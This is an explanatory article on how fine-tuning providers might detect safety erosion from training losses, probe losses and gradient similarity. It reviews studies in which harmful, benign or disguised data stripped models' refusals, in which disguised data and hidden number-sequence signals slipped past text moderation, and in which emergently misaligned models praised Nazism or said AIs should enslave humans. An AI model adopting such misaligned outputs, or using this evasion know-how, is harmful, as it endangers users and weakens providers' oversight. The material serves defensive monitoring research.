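# Detecting what a fine-tuning run is teaching from its losses and gradients

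## What a fine-tuning service can see, and what text checks miss

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Several companies sell it as a hosted service. A customer uploads conversations that show how the model should answer, the company trains its own model on them, and the customer pays to use the result. Below, "provider" means the company, and "job" means one such run, including its dataset, training settings and resulting model.

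The models that fine-tuning services offer have already had safety training and mostly refuse to help with weapons or fraud. Fine-tuning can cause safety erosion, meaning that the model refuses harmful requests less reliably or otherwise stops behaving as its developer intended. The checks that providers describe publicly work on text. Software screens the customer's examples before training, or questions the model afterwards. The training run also produces many numbers that a provider could examine.

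Much of the early research involved OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI closed the service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop taking new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Microsoft and Together AI, a cloud company that hosts models, sell similar services.

### One job, from upload to deployment

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe a two-stage pipeline. The provider first aligns its model, which includes training it to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tunes the aligned model on each customer's data. Providers do not usually repeat the alignment afterwards, because doing so for every job would cost too much and might undo some of what the customer paid for.

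The customer supplies a file in which each line holds one conversation, typically a standing instruction (the system prompt), a user's message and the response the model should learn. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends hundreds or thousands. Under the procedure in Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, software then screens the file for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and the job fails before training starts if the content exceeds a set severity.

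Training goes through the file in batches of one or more examples. One pass through the whole file is an epoch, and at the end of each epoch the service saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model at that point. After the last epoch, the service tests the finished model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists thirteen categories of harm, and a model that fails too often in any one of them is blocked from deployment.

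Huang and colleagues assume that customers control only the data. This is a slight simplification, because Microsoft also lets customers choose settings that affect safety: the batch size, the number of epochs and a multiplier on the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the model.

### Loss, gradient and a training step

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The per-example loss measures how badly the model predicts the response in one training example: take the probability that the model gave to each token of the response, take the negative logarithm, and average. A model that was certain of every token would have a loss of zero. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning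 as a search for the change in the weights, Δθ, that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the weights of the aligned model, and sᵢ, uᵢ and aᵢ for the system prompt, user message and response in example i. Nothing in the formula mentions safety. Training fits the responses, whatever they are.

A toy model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, can illustrate the loss, the gradient and a training step. The model answers every request with a single token, "Sure" or "Sorry". For one request, the probability of "Sure" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. Both weights start at zero, so the probability is 0.5. The customer's example gives "Sure" as the right answer, so the loss on it is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The gradient is a vector of how the loss changes with each weight. Here it is (−0.3, −0.4), so raising either weight lowers the loss, and raising w₂ lowers it more. The gradient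 norm is the length of this vector, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. A training step moves the weights against the gradient. With a learning rate of 1, they become 0.3 and 0.4, the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47.

Suppose the model should refuse a second request, which is not in the customer's file, and its answer to that request depends only on the first weight, so z = w₁. The same training step has raised the probability of "Sure" on this request from 0.50 to 0.57. The model uses shared weights for all requests, so a step taken for one example changes its answers to others, and training on data that contain nothing unsafe can make the model less safe. This is also why some researchers compare customers' gradients with those of known harmful examples, a technique called gradient similarity.

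Real models have billions of weights, and a full gradient has one number for each. Many services train fewer numbers by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), as Microsoft does for its hosted jobs. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices for each large one, adding their product to it. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights, while a LoRA of rank 32 trains about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The gradient and the storage it needs shrink in the same proportion.

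Customers see a summary of all this. Microsoft shows them the loss on each training batch, the loss on a validation set (examples held back from training) after each epoch, and the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly. Together AI's *Fine-tuning quickstart* points customers to loss curves for every step, and the sample checkpoint in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* includes a validation loss of 0.134 and an accuracy of 87.4%. The provider keeps the weights and gradients. Customers usually can't see the loss on a single example either, because it is averaged with the rest of the batch. However, one Microsoft setting makes each batch 0.2% of the training set, so with a file of 500 examples, each batch loss is the loss on one example.

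The provider runs the computation, so it can record whatever it likes, including the loss and gradient of each example, the model's internal activations, and the loss on examples it chooses itself. Recording each example's gradient takes extra work, because ordinary training averages the gradients within a batch and discards them after the step.

The numbers that customers receive are a poor guide to safety. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and mixed a growing share of harmful examples into the data. Accuracy on the reviews hardly changed while the rate of harmful answers climbed. The loss on harmful text that the model had never seen was more informative, because it fell steeply when the training data were harmful and rose slightly when they were only film reviews.

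### Four kinds of job

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, then-current models from OpenAI and Meta. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, had GPT-4 grade every answer for harm from 1 to 5, and reported the share of answers with the worst grade as the harmfulness rate.

Openly harmful training data contain examples of the model complying with requests it should refuse. Fine-tuning on ten such examples, for less than $0.20, raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8% and that of Llama-2 from 0.3% to 50%, although Microsoft advises its customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. Text screening should catch such data, and the failures in 2023 seem to have come from the particular tools used. Out of 100 harmful answers, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 21, Google's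 Perspective 17 and the open-source Detoxify 27, whereas GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the worst grade. Huang and colleagues think such files come more often from customers who collected harmful material by accident and uploaded it unread than from attackers.

The 2023 study also found that ordinary data can erode safety. One epoch on Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly, a similar dataset, did somewhat less damage. On Llama-2, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the harm, so the same file can do more damage in one job than in another, and reading the file would not reveal the difference.

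*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) treats the erosion of guardrails by benign data as established and cites several papers for it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured it with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that draw an answer judged unsafe, usually by another language model. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the ASR of aligned models rose from near zero to 85.7% in the worst case, while accuracy on a science quiz dropped by only about 10%. The models had gone through fairly simple alignment procedures, so a commercial model might be less affected.

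Guo and colleagues also suggest why so little data can weaken safety so much. The damaged models still had an internal signal for refusal, but a signal for compliance now outweighed it in the last layers. Making the models begin their answers with a stock refusal phrase halved the ASR without any retraining. On this account, benign fine-tuning shifts the balance towards compliance but leaves the model's knowledge of what is harmful largely in place. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) observes that toxicity detectors can remove explicitly harmful examples, but benign examples that degrade safety tend to pass screening.

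Another kind of job uses narrow bad data that has broad effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazi ideology or said that AIs should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's message openly asked for it, for teaching purposes for example. A screen that judged only the answers would therefore have rated two very different datasets the same.

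This effect is called emergent misalignment, which means broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) define it more strictly in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Fine-tuning must have caused the increase in bad behaviour, both the prompts and the content of the bad answers must lie outside the training domain, and the change must be more than a loss of ability. This definition excludes a model that learned bad medical advice and now gives more of it, as well as a model that has become incoherent.

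Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals, and tests for one can miss the other. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code still mostly refused explicit harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did not show the broad misalignment. A provider that measured only the attack success rate (ASR) could therefore pass an emergently misaligned model.

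Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the datasets. Others had reported quick recovery after a little corrective training, but this largely disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for response length. Domingues and colleagues add that measured rates change with the choice of questions, judge and threshold. These findings are a reason for some caution about a percentage from a single study, but they don't show that the effect is unreal.

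Text checks can also miss data that someone has disguised on purpose. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations that were meant to make a model put obedience first but contained no toxic or sensitive words. No moderation tool they tried flagged any of the ten, and neither did GPT-4, which had caught every openly harmful example. Fine-tuning on these ten conversations nonetheless raised the harmfulness rate from zero to 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and to 72.1% in Llama-2. A more careful reader might still notice something odd in the conversations' emphasis on obedience.

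Some harmful training data may contain nothing for a text check to find. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model made misaligned by training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence that contained a number with sinister associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. A customer could therefore cause this kind of harm without intending to.

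### Counting hits and false alarms

The ASR describes a model. Other measures describe a monitor, meaning any procedure that gives each example or job a score for danger and flags those above a threshold. Suppose a monitor examines 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are bad:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad jobs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless jobs | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs that the monitor wrongly flags, 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 15 out of 64, or 23%. With ten times as many harmless jobs and the same 20 bad ones, the false positive rate would stay at 5%, but precision would fall to 3%.

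Two further measures summarise how well the scores rank bad jobs above harmless ones across all thresholds. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad job scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half, so random scoring would get 0.5. AUPRC averages precision as the threshold is lowered until every bad job is caught, and random scoring would get the share of bad jobs, here 0.02. If the monitor in the table gave only "flag" or "pass" as its score, its AUC would be 0.85 and its AUPRC about 0.18. Someone who saw only the AUC would think much better of the monitor than someone who saw only the AUPRC. When bad jobs are rare, AUPRC and the false positive rate are closer to what a provider's staff would experience.

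A monitor could score a fine-tuning run using its training text or its losses and gradients. Harmless instructions, insecure code and strings of digits have all changed models in ways that a reader of the data would have struggled to predict, so measuring the change directly is appealing. But when Guo and colleagues selected benign examples by how much their gradients conflicted with safety, the low-conflict examples did about as much damage as the high-conflict ones, and so did a random selection. Researchers disagree about whether the change an example causes in the model is a better sign of danger than its text.

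## The case for watching loss and gradient size during the run

A provider that wants to measure how a job is changing its model could start with numbers that training already produces. The software computes the loss on every batch to work out the gradient. It usually computes the gradient norm as well, because many training programs shrink any gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit. Saving these figures takes very little extra computing or storage.

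Safety training leaves a model that gives a low probability to harmful answers and a high probability to refusals. A file that teaches compliance with harmful requests therefore contains text that the model predicts badly, so training on it should produce higher losses and larger gradients than training on recipes or tax questions. These signals don't depend on how the words look to a reader, so in principle they could reveal disguised conversations as well as open abuse. They also arrive while the job is still running, when the provider can stop it. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) provide some direct support in *Antibody*. They measured the gradient norm of each example at the start of fine-tuning and found that, in a model with ordinary safety training, the harmful examples had large norms relative to the benign ones.

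The case for watching these numbers is weakest for training loss, the one customers know best.

### Two jobs with the same curve

The toy model from the previous section answers every request with "Sure" or "Sorry" and has two weights, which start at zero. Suppose job A trains it on a single example, a request whose right answer is "Sure". Job B uses the same request, but the right answer is "Sorry", perhaps because the customer is a bank whose assistant should discuss only accounts. The model starts with no preference between the two answers, so each training step moves the weights equally far in both jobs, but in opposite directions.

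| Training steps | Training loss (both jobs) | Gradient norm (both jobs) | Loss on an unsafe "Sure", job A | Loss on an unsafe "Sure", job B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.11 |

The last two columns are for the second request from that example, which the model should refuse and which neither customer included in the training data. Job A makes the unsafe answer more likely and job B makes it less likely. Nobody could use the training losses or gradient norms to tell the jobs apart.

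Real fine-tuning jobs are never exact mirror images, but the training loss has the same limitation in all of them. An honest file full of specialist jargon may start with a higher loss than a harmful file written in fluent, ordinary prose.

Within a single harmful dataset, the training loss is a fair guide to how far the model has learned what the data teaches, provided that someone already knows what that is. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several open models on narrow bad data and found that, in most cases, broad misalignment grew roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell. They also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned. They found no convincing case, and the apparent exceptions shrank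 as they used more test questions.

Even then, the curve may look uneventful when the harm begins. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both repeats. In the seven runs that showed the effect, the models had on average reached 93% of their final skill at writing insecure code by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level by step 8 of 40, and its alignment then fell sharply. A logarithmic relation between loss and harm would help to explain this, because cutting the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 would do as much harm as cutting it from 2 to 1 but would hardly show on a plot.

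Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early, which would have avoided the misalignment in five of the seven runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. But a provider could not identify the stopping point from the loss curve. The last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36, and finding it required a set of behavioural tests at each checkpoint and a second model trained on a harmless version of the same data, which does not exist for a real customer's file.

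### Loss on answers the customer never sees

For a real model, a provider can produce something like the last two columns of the table. The provider writes a fixed set of harmful requests, pairs each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and keeps the set out of training. At intervals during the customer's job, it computes the average loss on the harmful answers and on the refusals. Harmful answers are becoming more likely if their loss falls, and refusals are becoming less likely if theirs rises.

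These probe losses take little computation because they need no gradients. In a job with 1,000 examples and 20 epochs, testing 50 requests after each epoch, with two answers each, means running the model forward over 2,000 texts. Training runs the model forward and backward over 20,000 texts, so the probe would add roughly 5% to the computation.

The clearest measurements come from *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which reports the comparison mentioned earlier. The loss on unseen harmful text fell during a job with purely harmful data and rose slightly during one on SST2, the film-review data. The loss on the harmful training examples followed the same pattern. The share of harmful answers climbed during the harmful job and barely changed during the SST2 job.

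In their survey, Huang and colleagues track the model's loss on the refusals it learned in safety training, which they call the alignment loss. The larger the share of harmful data in the customer's file, the higher this loss was after fine-tuning. In a version of the model without safety training, the loss started high and stayed high. Measuring the loss on refusals is therefore informative only for a model that has already learned to refuse.

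These experiments were close to a best case for the method. The researchers did the safety training themselves, on 1,000 examples, and continued until the loss on them was almost zero, which makes any forgetting easy to see. The harmful training data and the harmful probes came from the same collection. The harmless job used SST2, where each answer is a single word, "positive" or "negative", so it put little pressure on the model to change how it begins a longer reply. According to the survey, the team also chose a small learning rate partly because it kept fine-tuning from raising the harmful score much. The experiments left out the harmless jobs that matter most to a provider, such as the Alpaca run that made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe in 2023. Probe losses might well have detected that kind of decline, but the published curves don't show whether they would.

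Averaging the loss over whole answers can also hide a real change. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared a fine-tuned model's predictions, token by token, with those of the safe original and of a deliberately degraded copy. The largest shifts towards the degraded copy came in the first few tokens of the response, where the start of a refusal was replaced by the start of a compliant answer. If the loss on the first five tokens of a 200-token harmful answer falls from 6 to 1 and nothing else changes, the model becomes far more likely to start complying, but the average loss falls by only 0.125. A provider would do better to record the loss on the opening tokens separately, while still recording the rest, since Li and colleagues also saw marked shifts at some later positions.

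Emergent misalignment is harder to catch this way, because models with this problem still mostly refuse explicit harmful requests. Rao and colleagues ran StrongREJECT, a standard set of such requests, on models they had trained on risky financial advice, and got no strong signal. The loss on a refusal probe would probably barely change either. Adding everyday questions with malicious answers to a provider's probe set seems worth trying, but none of these papers measured the loss on such a probe.

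The *Booster* paper's main purpose was to build a defence, and the defence would change what a probe measures. Before any customer uses the model, the provider trains it to minimise

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

where w stands for the weights, f for the loss on refusals and h for the loss on harmful answers. The bracket is the amount by which one simulated step of harmful training, of length α, would lower the harmful loss, and λ sets how much this counts. A model trained in this way should learn harmful data more slowly, so its probe curve should fall more slowly too, and an alarm threshold set on an ordinary model might be too high for it. The defence itself is only partial. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it with files that were 20% harmful, the share of harmful answers was 9% after a job on school mathematics and 37% after one on open-ended instructions.

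### Loss on each example

A probe can show that a fine-tuning job is going wrong but not which of the customer's examples are responsible. The obvious way to find them is to compute the loss on each example and flag those with the highest loss, because examples with wrong or hostile answers tend to be outliers and take a model longer to learn.

This works only during a limited window of training. An ordinary example might have a loss of 2.1 before training, 0.4 after two epochs and 0.1 after ten, while a bad one has losses of 2.4, 1.6 and 0.1. Both losses start high because the model hasn't trained on any of the file, and both end low because it has memorised the two examples. Only the middle measurement separates them clearly, and nobody knows beforehand when that separation will appear in a given job. Nguyen and colleagues' loss curves illustrate how the window closes, since standard fine-tuning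 lowered the loss on both harmful and benign examples.

One response is to look at how quickly the model forgets each example afterwards. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, trained models on a mixture of unsafe, safe and ordinary task data, and then trained them further on safe examples only. LLaMA-7B, the largest model they tried, forgot the unsafe examples much faster than the rest. They built a filter on this finding:

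1. Train a copy of the model on the customer's whole file.
2. Train that copy for another 1,000 steps on safe examples.
3. Have it answer each of the customer's prompts again, and measure how many of the words in the original answer it has lost.
4. Remove every example whose loss of overlap exceeds a threshold, and train the original model on what remains.

The filter thus measures changes in the generated text, but it uses the same idea as per-example loss. Zhao and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines precision with the share of unsafe examples caught. The last column below is a baseline calculated for comparison, the F1 of a filter that flags every example.

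| Unsafe share of the file | Bias | Toxicity | Other harmful answers | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.3 | 81.2 | 68.7 | 40.0 |
| 50% | 90.6 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 66.7 |
| 75% | 91.1 | 86.3 | 73.4 | 85.7 |

Judged against the baseline, the filter does not seem to become more accurate as the data get worse, although Zhao and colleagues interpret the rising scores that way. F1 rises almost automatically as unsafe examples become more common, and at 75% the filter did worse on the last kind of harm than flagging everything would have. The result at 25% is the most impressive of the three, and that share is the closest to a real customer's file, though it is probably still far higher than usual.

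The filter cleaned the data fairly well. Training on the unfiltered mixture gave LLaMA-7B a bias score of 0.57, where zero means no bias, and filtering reduced this to 0.08. Extra safety training after the job gave a lower bias score, 0.01, but it also cut the model's score on the customer's reading-comprehension task from 82.4 to 75.7. The filtered model scored 83.1 on that task. The method has two important limits. The smallest model in the study showed no difference in forgetting, and the safe examples had to concern the same kind of harm as the unsafe ones, so the provider needs to know roughly what it is looking for. The filter also adds computation, because every job has to run twice, with another training run in between.

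A second response is to compare two losses on the same text. Some text is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to safety, and subtracting one loss from the other removes much of that difficulty. Li and colleagues use two reference models, one trained on harmful data and the other on good examples of the customer's task. Each token's score is its loss under the task model minus its loss under the harmful model, so a high score means that the token is more typical of harmful answers than of the task. Their method ranks all the tokens in the file and excludes the highest-scoring fraction from training, but keeps the rest of each example. The reference models are complete before the job starts, so the scores don't depend on measuring at the right moment during the run. But the provider needs trustworthy examples of the customer's task, and it may have none apart from the file it is trying to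 check.

The method that Nguyen and colleagues call Antibody needs only one model. For each request x, it compares the probability of the customer's answer y with that of a stock refusal y_r:

r = log [π(y | x) / π(y_r | x)]

When a request is harmful, a model with safety training should be more likely to give the refusal than the customer's answer, which makes r low. When the request is ordinary, the customer's answer should be more likely, which makes r high. At every training step, Antibody turns the scores in a batch into weights that add up to one and multiplies each example's gradient by its weight. In a batch of two examples with scores of 2 and −2, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.02, so the model would learn almost nothing from the second example.

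The main test fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 800 school mathematics problems and 200 harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 23.9% of the test requests. Antibody first changes the safety training, in a way similar to *Booster*, and this alone reduced the figure to 13.0%. Adding the weights reduced it to 4.4%. A last addition to the safety training, which teaches the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step, brought it to 1.2%. The full method also scored higher on mathematics than ordinary fine-tuning, at 15.1% against 10.9%. Fine-tuning took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, which is a small absolute increase but 77% more time on every job. The provider also has to do nearly five extra hours of safety training once.

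Antibody did less well on open-ended instructions, where 24.2% of answers were still harmful, compared with 39.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its protection also began to weaken at a learning rate ten times the default. It probably wouldn't help with data such as insecure code, because a safe model has no reason to refuse an ordinary programming request. The customer's answer would get a high score whether or not it contained a security flaw.

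Nguyen and colleagues use the scores to limit damage and do not report how well the scores would work as an alarm. A provider that wanted an alarm should record r itself and ignore the weights. The weights in a batch add up to one, so they only rank examples against others in the same batch. An all-bad batch would therefore look the same as an all-good one.

### The size of the gradient

Of all the signals, the gradient norm takes the least compute to track, and in 2025 it seemed able to give early warning of misalignment. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and colleagues reported that a model can switch sharply from aligned to misaligned during fine-tuning, with a spike in the gradient norm. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper, places that switch within a narrow window of training steps. It also describes work by Arnold and Lörch, who found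 that the model's behaviour changed well after the norm had peaked. If that held generally, a provider could watch for the peak and stop the job before the model began to behave badly.

Another of Arnold and Lörch's results makes this less promising. Schreiber and Goldstein report that, in that work, alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in the model's behaviour and deteriorated last, after style and persona had changed. A peak in the gradient norm reflects everything the model is learning at that point. If so little of the change concerns alignment, a harmless run that gives the model a strong new style might produce much the same peak.

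Rao and colleagues then tried to reproduce the spike. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, using LoRAs of rank 1 and rank 32. Some runs trained on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, while others started with the safe ones. At regular intervals they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers.

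The models became misaligned without a clear warning in the norm. It spiked near step 200, but Rao and colleagues consider that spike spurious. In the rank-1 run, the LoRA weights also abruptly changed direction near that step. This did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not recur in the later phases. The norm also jumped at about steps 700 and 1,400, when the researchers switched datasets. The first switch was from risky answers to safe ones, so a jump can mean that the data have improved.

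This failed replication used one model and one main dataset. Rao and colleagues plot norms from rank-32 runs, whereas the original setup used rank 1, so the original spike may be real in that very constrained setting. Even so, that would be of little help to a provider, because a commercial job is more likely to resemble the rank-32 runs.

Rao and colleagues found that norms were lower overall while the model trained on safe answers than while it trained on risky ones. They suggest that the model may resist misalignment and so need larger updates to learn it, which would support watching the norm. But the safe answers were also much longer, and length alone can lower the norm. Like the loss, an example's gradient is an average over its tokens. If the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the norm of their average shrinks with the square root of the length.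 An answer four times as long would then have half the norm. The difference in length largely explained the quick recovery from misalignment that the team first saw, but they don't report whether it also explains the gap in the norms.

The gradient norm also depends on the model's earlier safety training. In Nguyen and colleagues' ordinary model, harmful examples had relatively large norms, but after Antibody's safety training, their norms were smaller than those of benign examples. An alarm for large gradients would have helped catch harmful examples in the ordinary model, but would have tended to flag benign ones instead in the safety-trained model.

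Testing the model's behaviour during the run may give an earlier and clearer warning. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on flawed medical or mathematical data and tested it every two steps. In the medical runs, the model began inventing facts at step 2 and giving malicious answers at steps 14 to 16. Park and colleagues therefore propose invented facts as a warning sign, but it would not be reliable everywhere. In the mathematical runs, the score for invented facts passed 60 out of 100 while malicious answers stayed close to zero. Such tests take more computation than calculating a gradient norm, since the model has to write answers and another model has to grade them, but the provider knows what a high score means.

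On this evidence, the gradient norm is worth recording but too unreliable to serve as an alarm for emergent misalignment. It could still help a provider choose which jobs to examine more closely, as long as the provider compares jobs with the same starting model, the same LoRA settings and answers of similar length. Even then, some differences would not show up in the norm at all. Jobs A and B had identical norms at every step while their weights moved in opposite directions, and only the direction of the gradient could have distinguished them.

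## The case for comparing each example's gradient with harmful ones

Jobs A and B differed in the direction their examples pushed the weights, and some researchers think a provider should measure that direction for each example. They consider an example dangerous if training on it would move the model towards harmful behaviour, however innocent the text looks. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Follow the Gradient* that content filters struggle with harmless-looking data because they judge what a text contains, whereas a gradient describes how training on the text would update the model.

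The gradient is also available before training starts. A provider can compute the gradient of a customer's example without updating the weights, and compare it with the gradient of a harmful answer from its own collection. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the customer's example should make the harmful answer more likely.

### What a step on one example does to another

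Call the customer's example A, and let B be a harmful request paired with an answer that complies with it. The weights of the model are θ, the losses on the two examples are L_A(θ) and L_B(θ), their gradients are ∇L_A(θ) and ∇L_B(θ), and the learning rate is η. One training step on A moves the weights to

θ′ = θ − η∇L_A(θ)

When the weights change only slightly, the loss on B changes by approximately the dot product of its gradient and the change in the weights:

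L_B(θ′) ≈ L_B(θ) + ∇L_B(θ) · (θ′ − θ)

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Replacing θ′ − θ with −η∇L_A(θ) gives

L_B(θ) − L_B(θ′) ≈ η ∇L_A(θ) · ∇L_B(θ)

The loss on B therefore falls by approximately the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Training on A makes the harmful answer more likely if the dot product is positive and less likely if it is negative.

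We can check this in the toy model. At the start, the gradient of job A's only example is (−0.3, −0.4), and the gradient of an unsafe "Sure" on the second request is (−0.5, 0). Their dot product is 0.15, so with a learning rate of 1 the loss on the unsafe answer should fall by 0.15. It falls by 0.14. Job B's gradient is (0.3, 0.4), so the same loss should rise by 0.15, and it rises by 0.16. The approximation improves quickly as the steps get smaller. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted fall for job A is 0.0150 and the actual fall is 0.0149.

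*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) builds a method called TracIn on this result. TracIn estimates how much training on one example changed the loss on another over a whole run by adding up the predicted changes for every step that used the first example. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes at single steps had a correlation of 0.978. Recomputing gradients at every step would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses only a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this may make it less accurate. The practical version takes much less compute than influence functions, an older technique that also corrects for the curvature of the loss.

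If A and B are the same example, the dot product in this formula is the square of that example's gradient norm, so the norm measures how strongly training on an example would lower its own loss. Garima and colleagues ranked photographs by this measure to find mislabelled ones in a set where a tenth of the labels were wrong. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of the ranking. The norm is good for finding examples that the model predicts poorly, but a provider wants to know how training on them would affect the model's responses to other requests, which requires a second gradient.

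*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) aims to pick the training examples that would most improve a language model at a chosen skill, such as answering questions in several languages. This required two changes to the formula. First, most fine-tuning uses an optimiser called Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient according to earlier gradients, so the weights don't move exactly against the current gradient. LESS therefore replaces the gradient of A with the update that Adam would make, which it estimates after a short warm-up run. Second, short answers tend to have larger gradients, and raw dot products favoured them so heavily that the selected data worked markedly worse. LESS solves this by dividing each gradient by its norm. The dot product of two normalised gradients is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they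 are opposite.

Xia and colleagues also made the gradients small enough to store by using LoRA gradients and compressing each one to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. Training on the 5% of examples that LESS selected often gave better results than training on the whole collection. The selected examples tended to require the same kind of reasoning as the target task, while other methods often selected examples that matched its language or topic. This is some evidence that gradients reveal what an example teaches, although LESS was designed to find useful data, not dangerous data.

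### Ordinary examples that weaken refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, applied a simpler version of LESS to safety, to test whether particular examples in harmless datasets caused the loss of refusals that other researchers had observed. They started with Alpaca and Dolly, and used keywords to remove openly harmful entries and examples of refusals. Their harmful reference set was ten requests about illegal activities, each with an answer that complied, taken from the openly harmful data in Qi and colleagues' 2023 study. Their safe reference set paired the same ten requests with refusals or other safe answers.

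They computed all the gradients on Llama-2-7B-Chat before fine-tuning it, and normalised them as LESS does. They computed the loss over only the first ten tokens of each response, because they found gradients from those tokens more informative.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) helps explain why. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly at the first few tokens of its response. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests they tested. When they forced a version of the model without safety training to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 100 harmful examples and measured the loss and gradient norm at each position in the response. Both were much larger at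 the opening tokens, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six training steps. Averaging the gradient over a long answer would dilute this signal, just as averaging the loss does.

However, the ten-token window can miss the difference between a program with a security flaw and a secure one, because the two may begin identically. Reddy and colleagues use the gradient of the whole text instead.

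He and colleagues average the harmful reference gradients into one vector, g_harm, and the safe ones into another, g_safe. An example with gradient g then gets the score

g · g_harm − g · g_safe

A case with two weights shows why the second term matters. Suppose that g_harm is (1, 0) and g_safe is (0, 1), and that a customer's file contains three examples:

| Gradient of the example | Similarity to harmful reference | Similarity to safe reference | Score |
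|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The first two examples are equally similar to the harmful reference, and training on either would make harmful answers more likely. But the first would also make refusals less likely, while the second would increase the likelihood of refusals even more than that of harmful answers. The model's behaviour depends on how likely a harmful answer is relative to a refusal, so only the first of these two examples is dangerous. The third example would make both kinds of answer less likely, but the likelihood of refusals would fall more, so it would still shift the model slightly towards complying. It would seem the safest of the three to a provider who looked only at the harmful reference.

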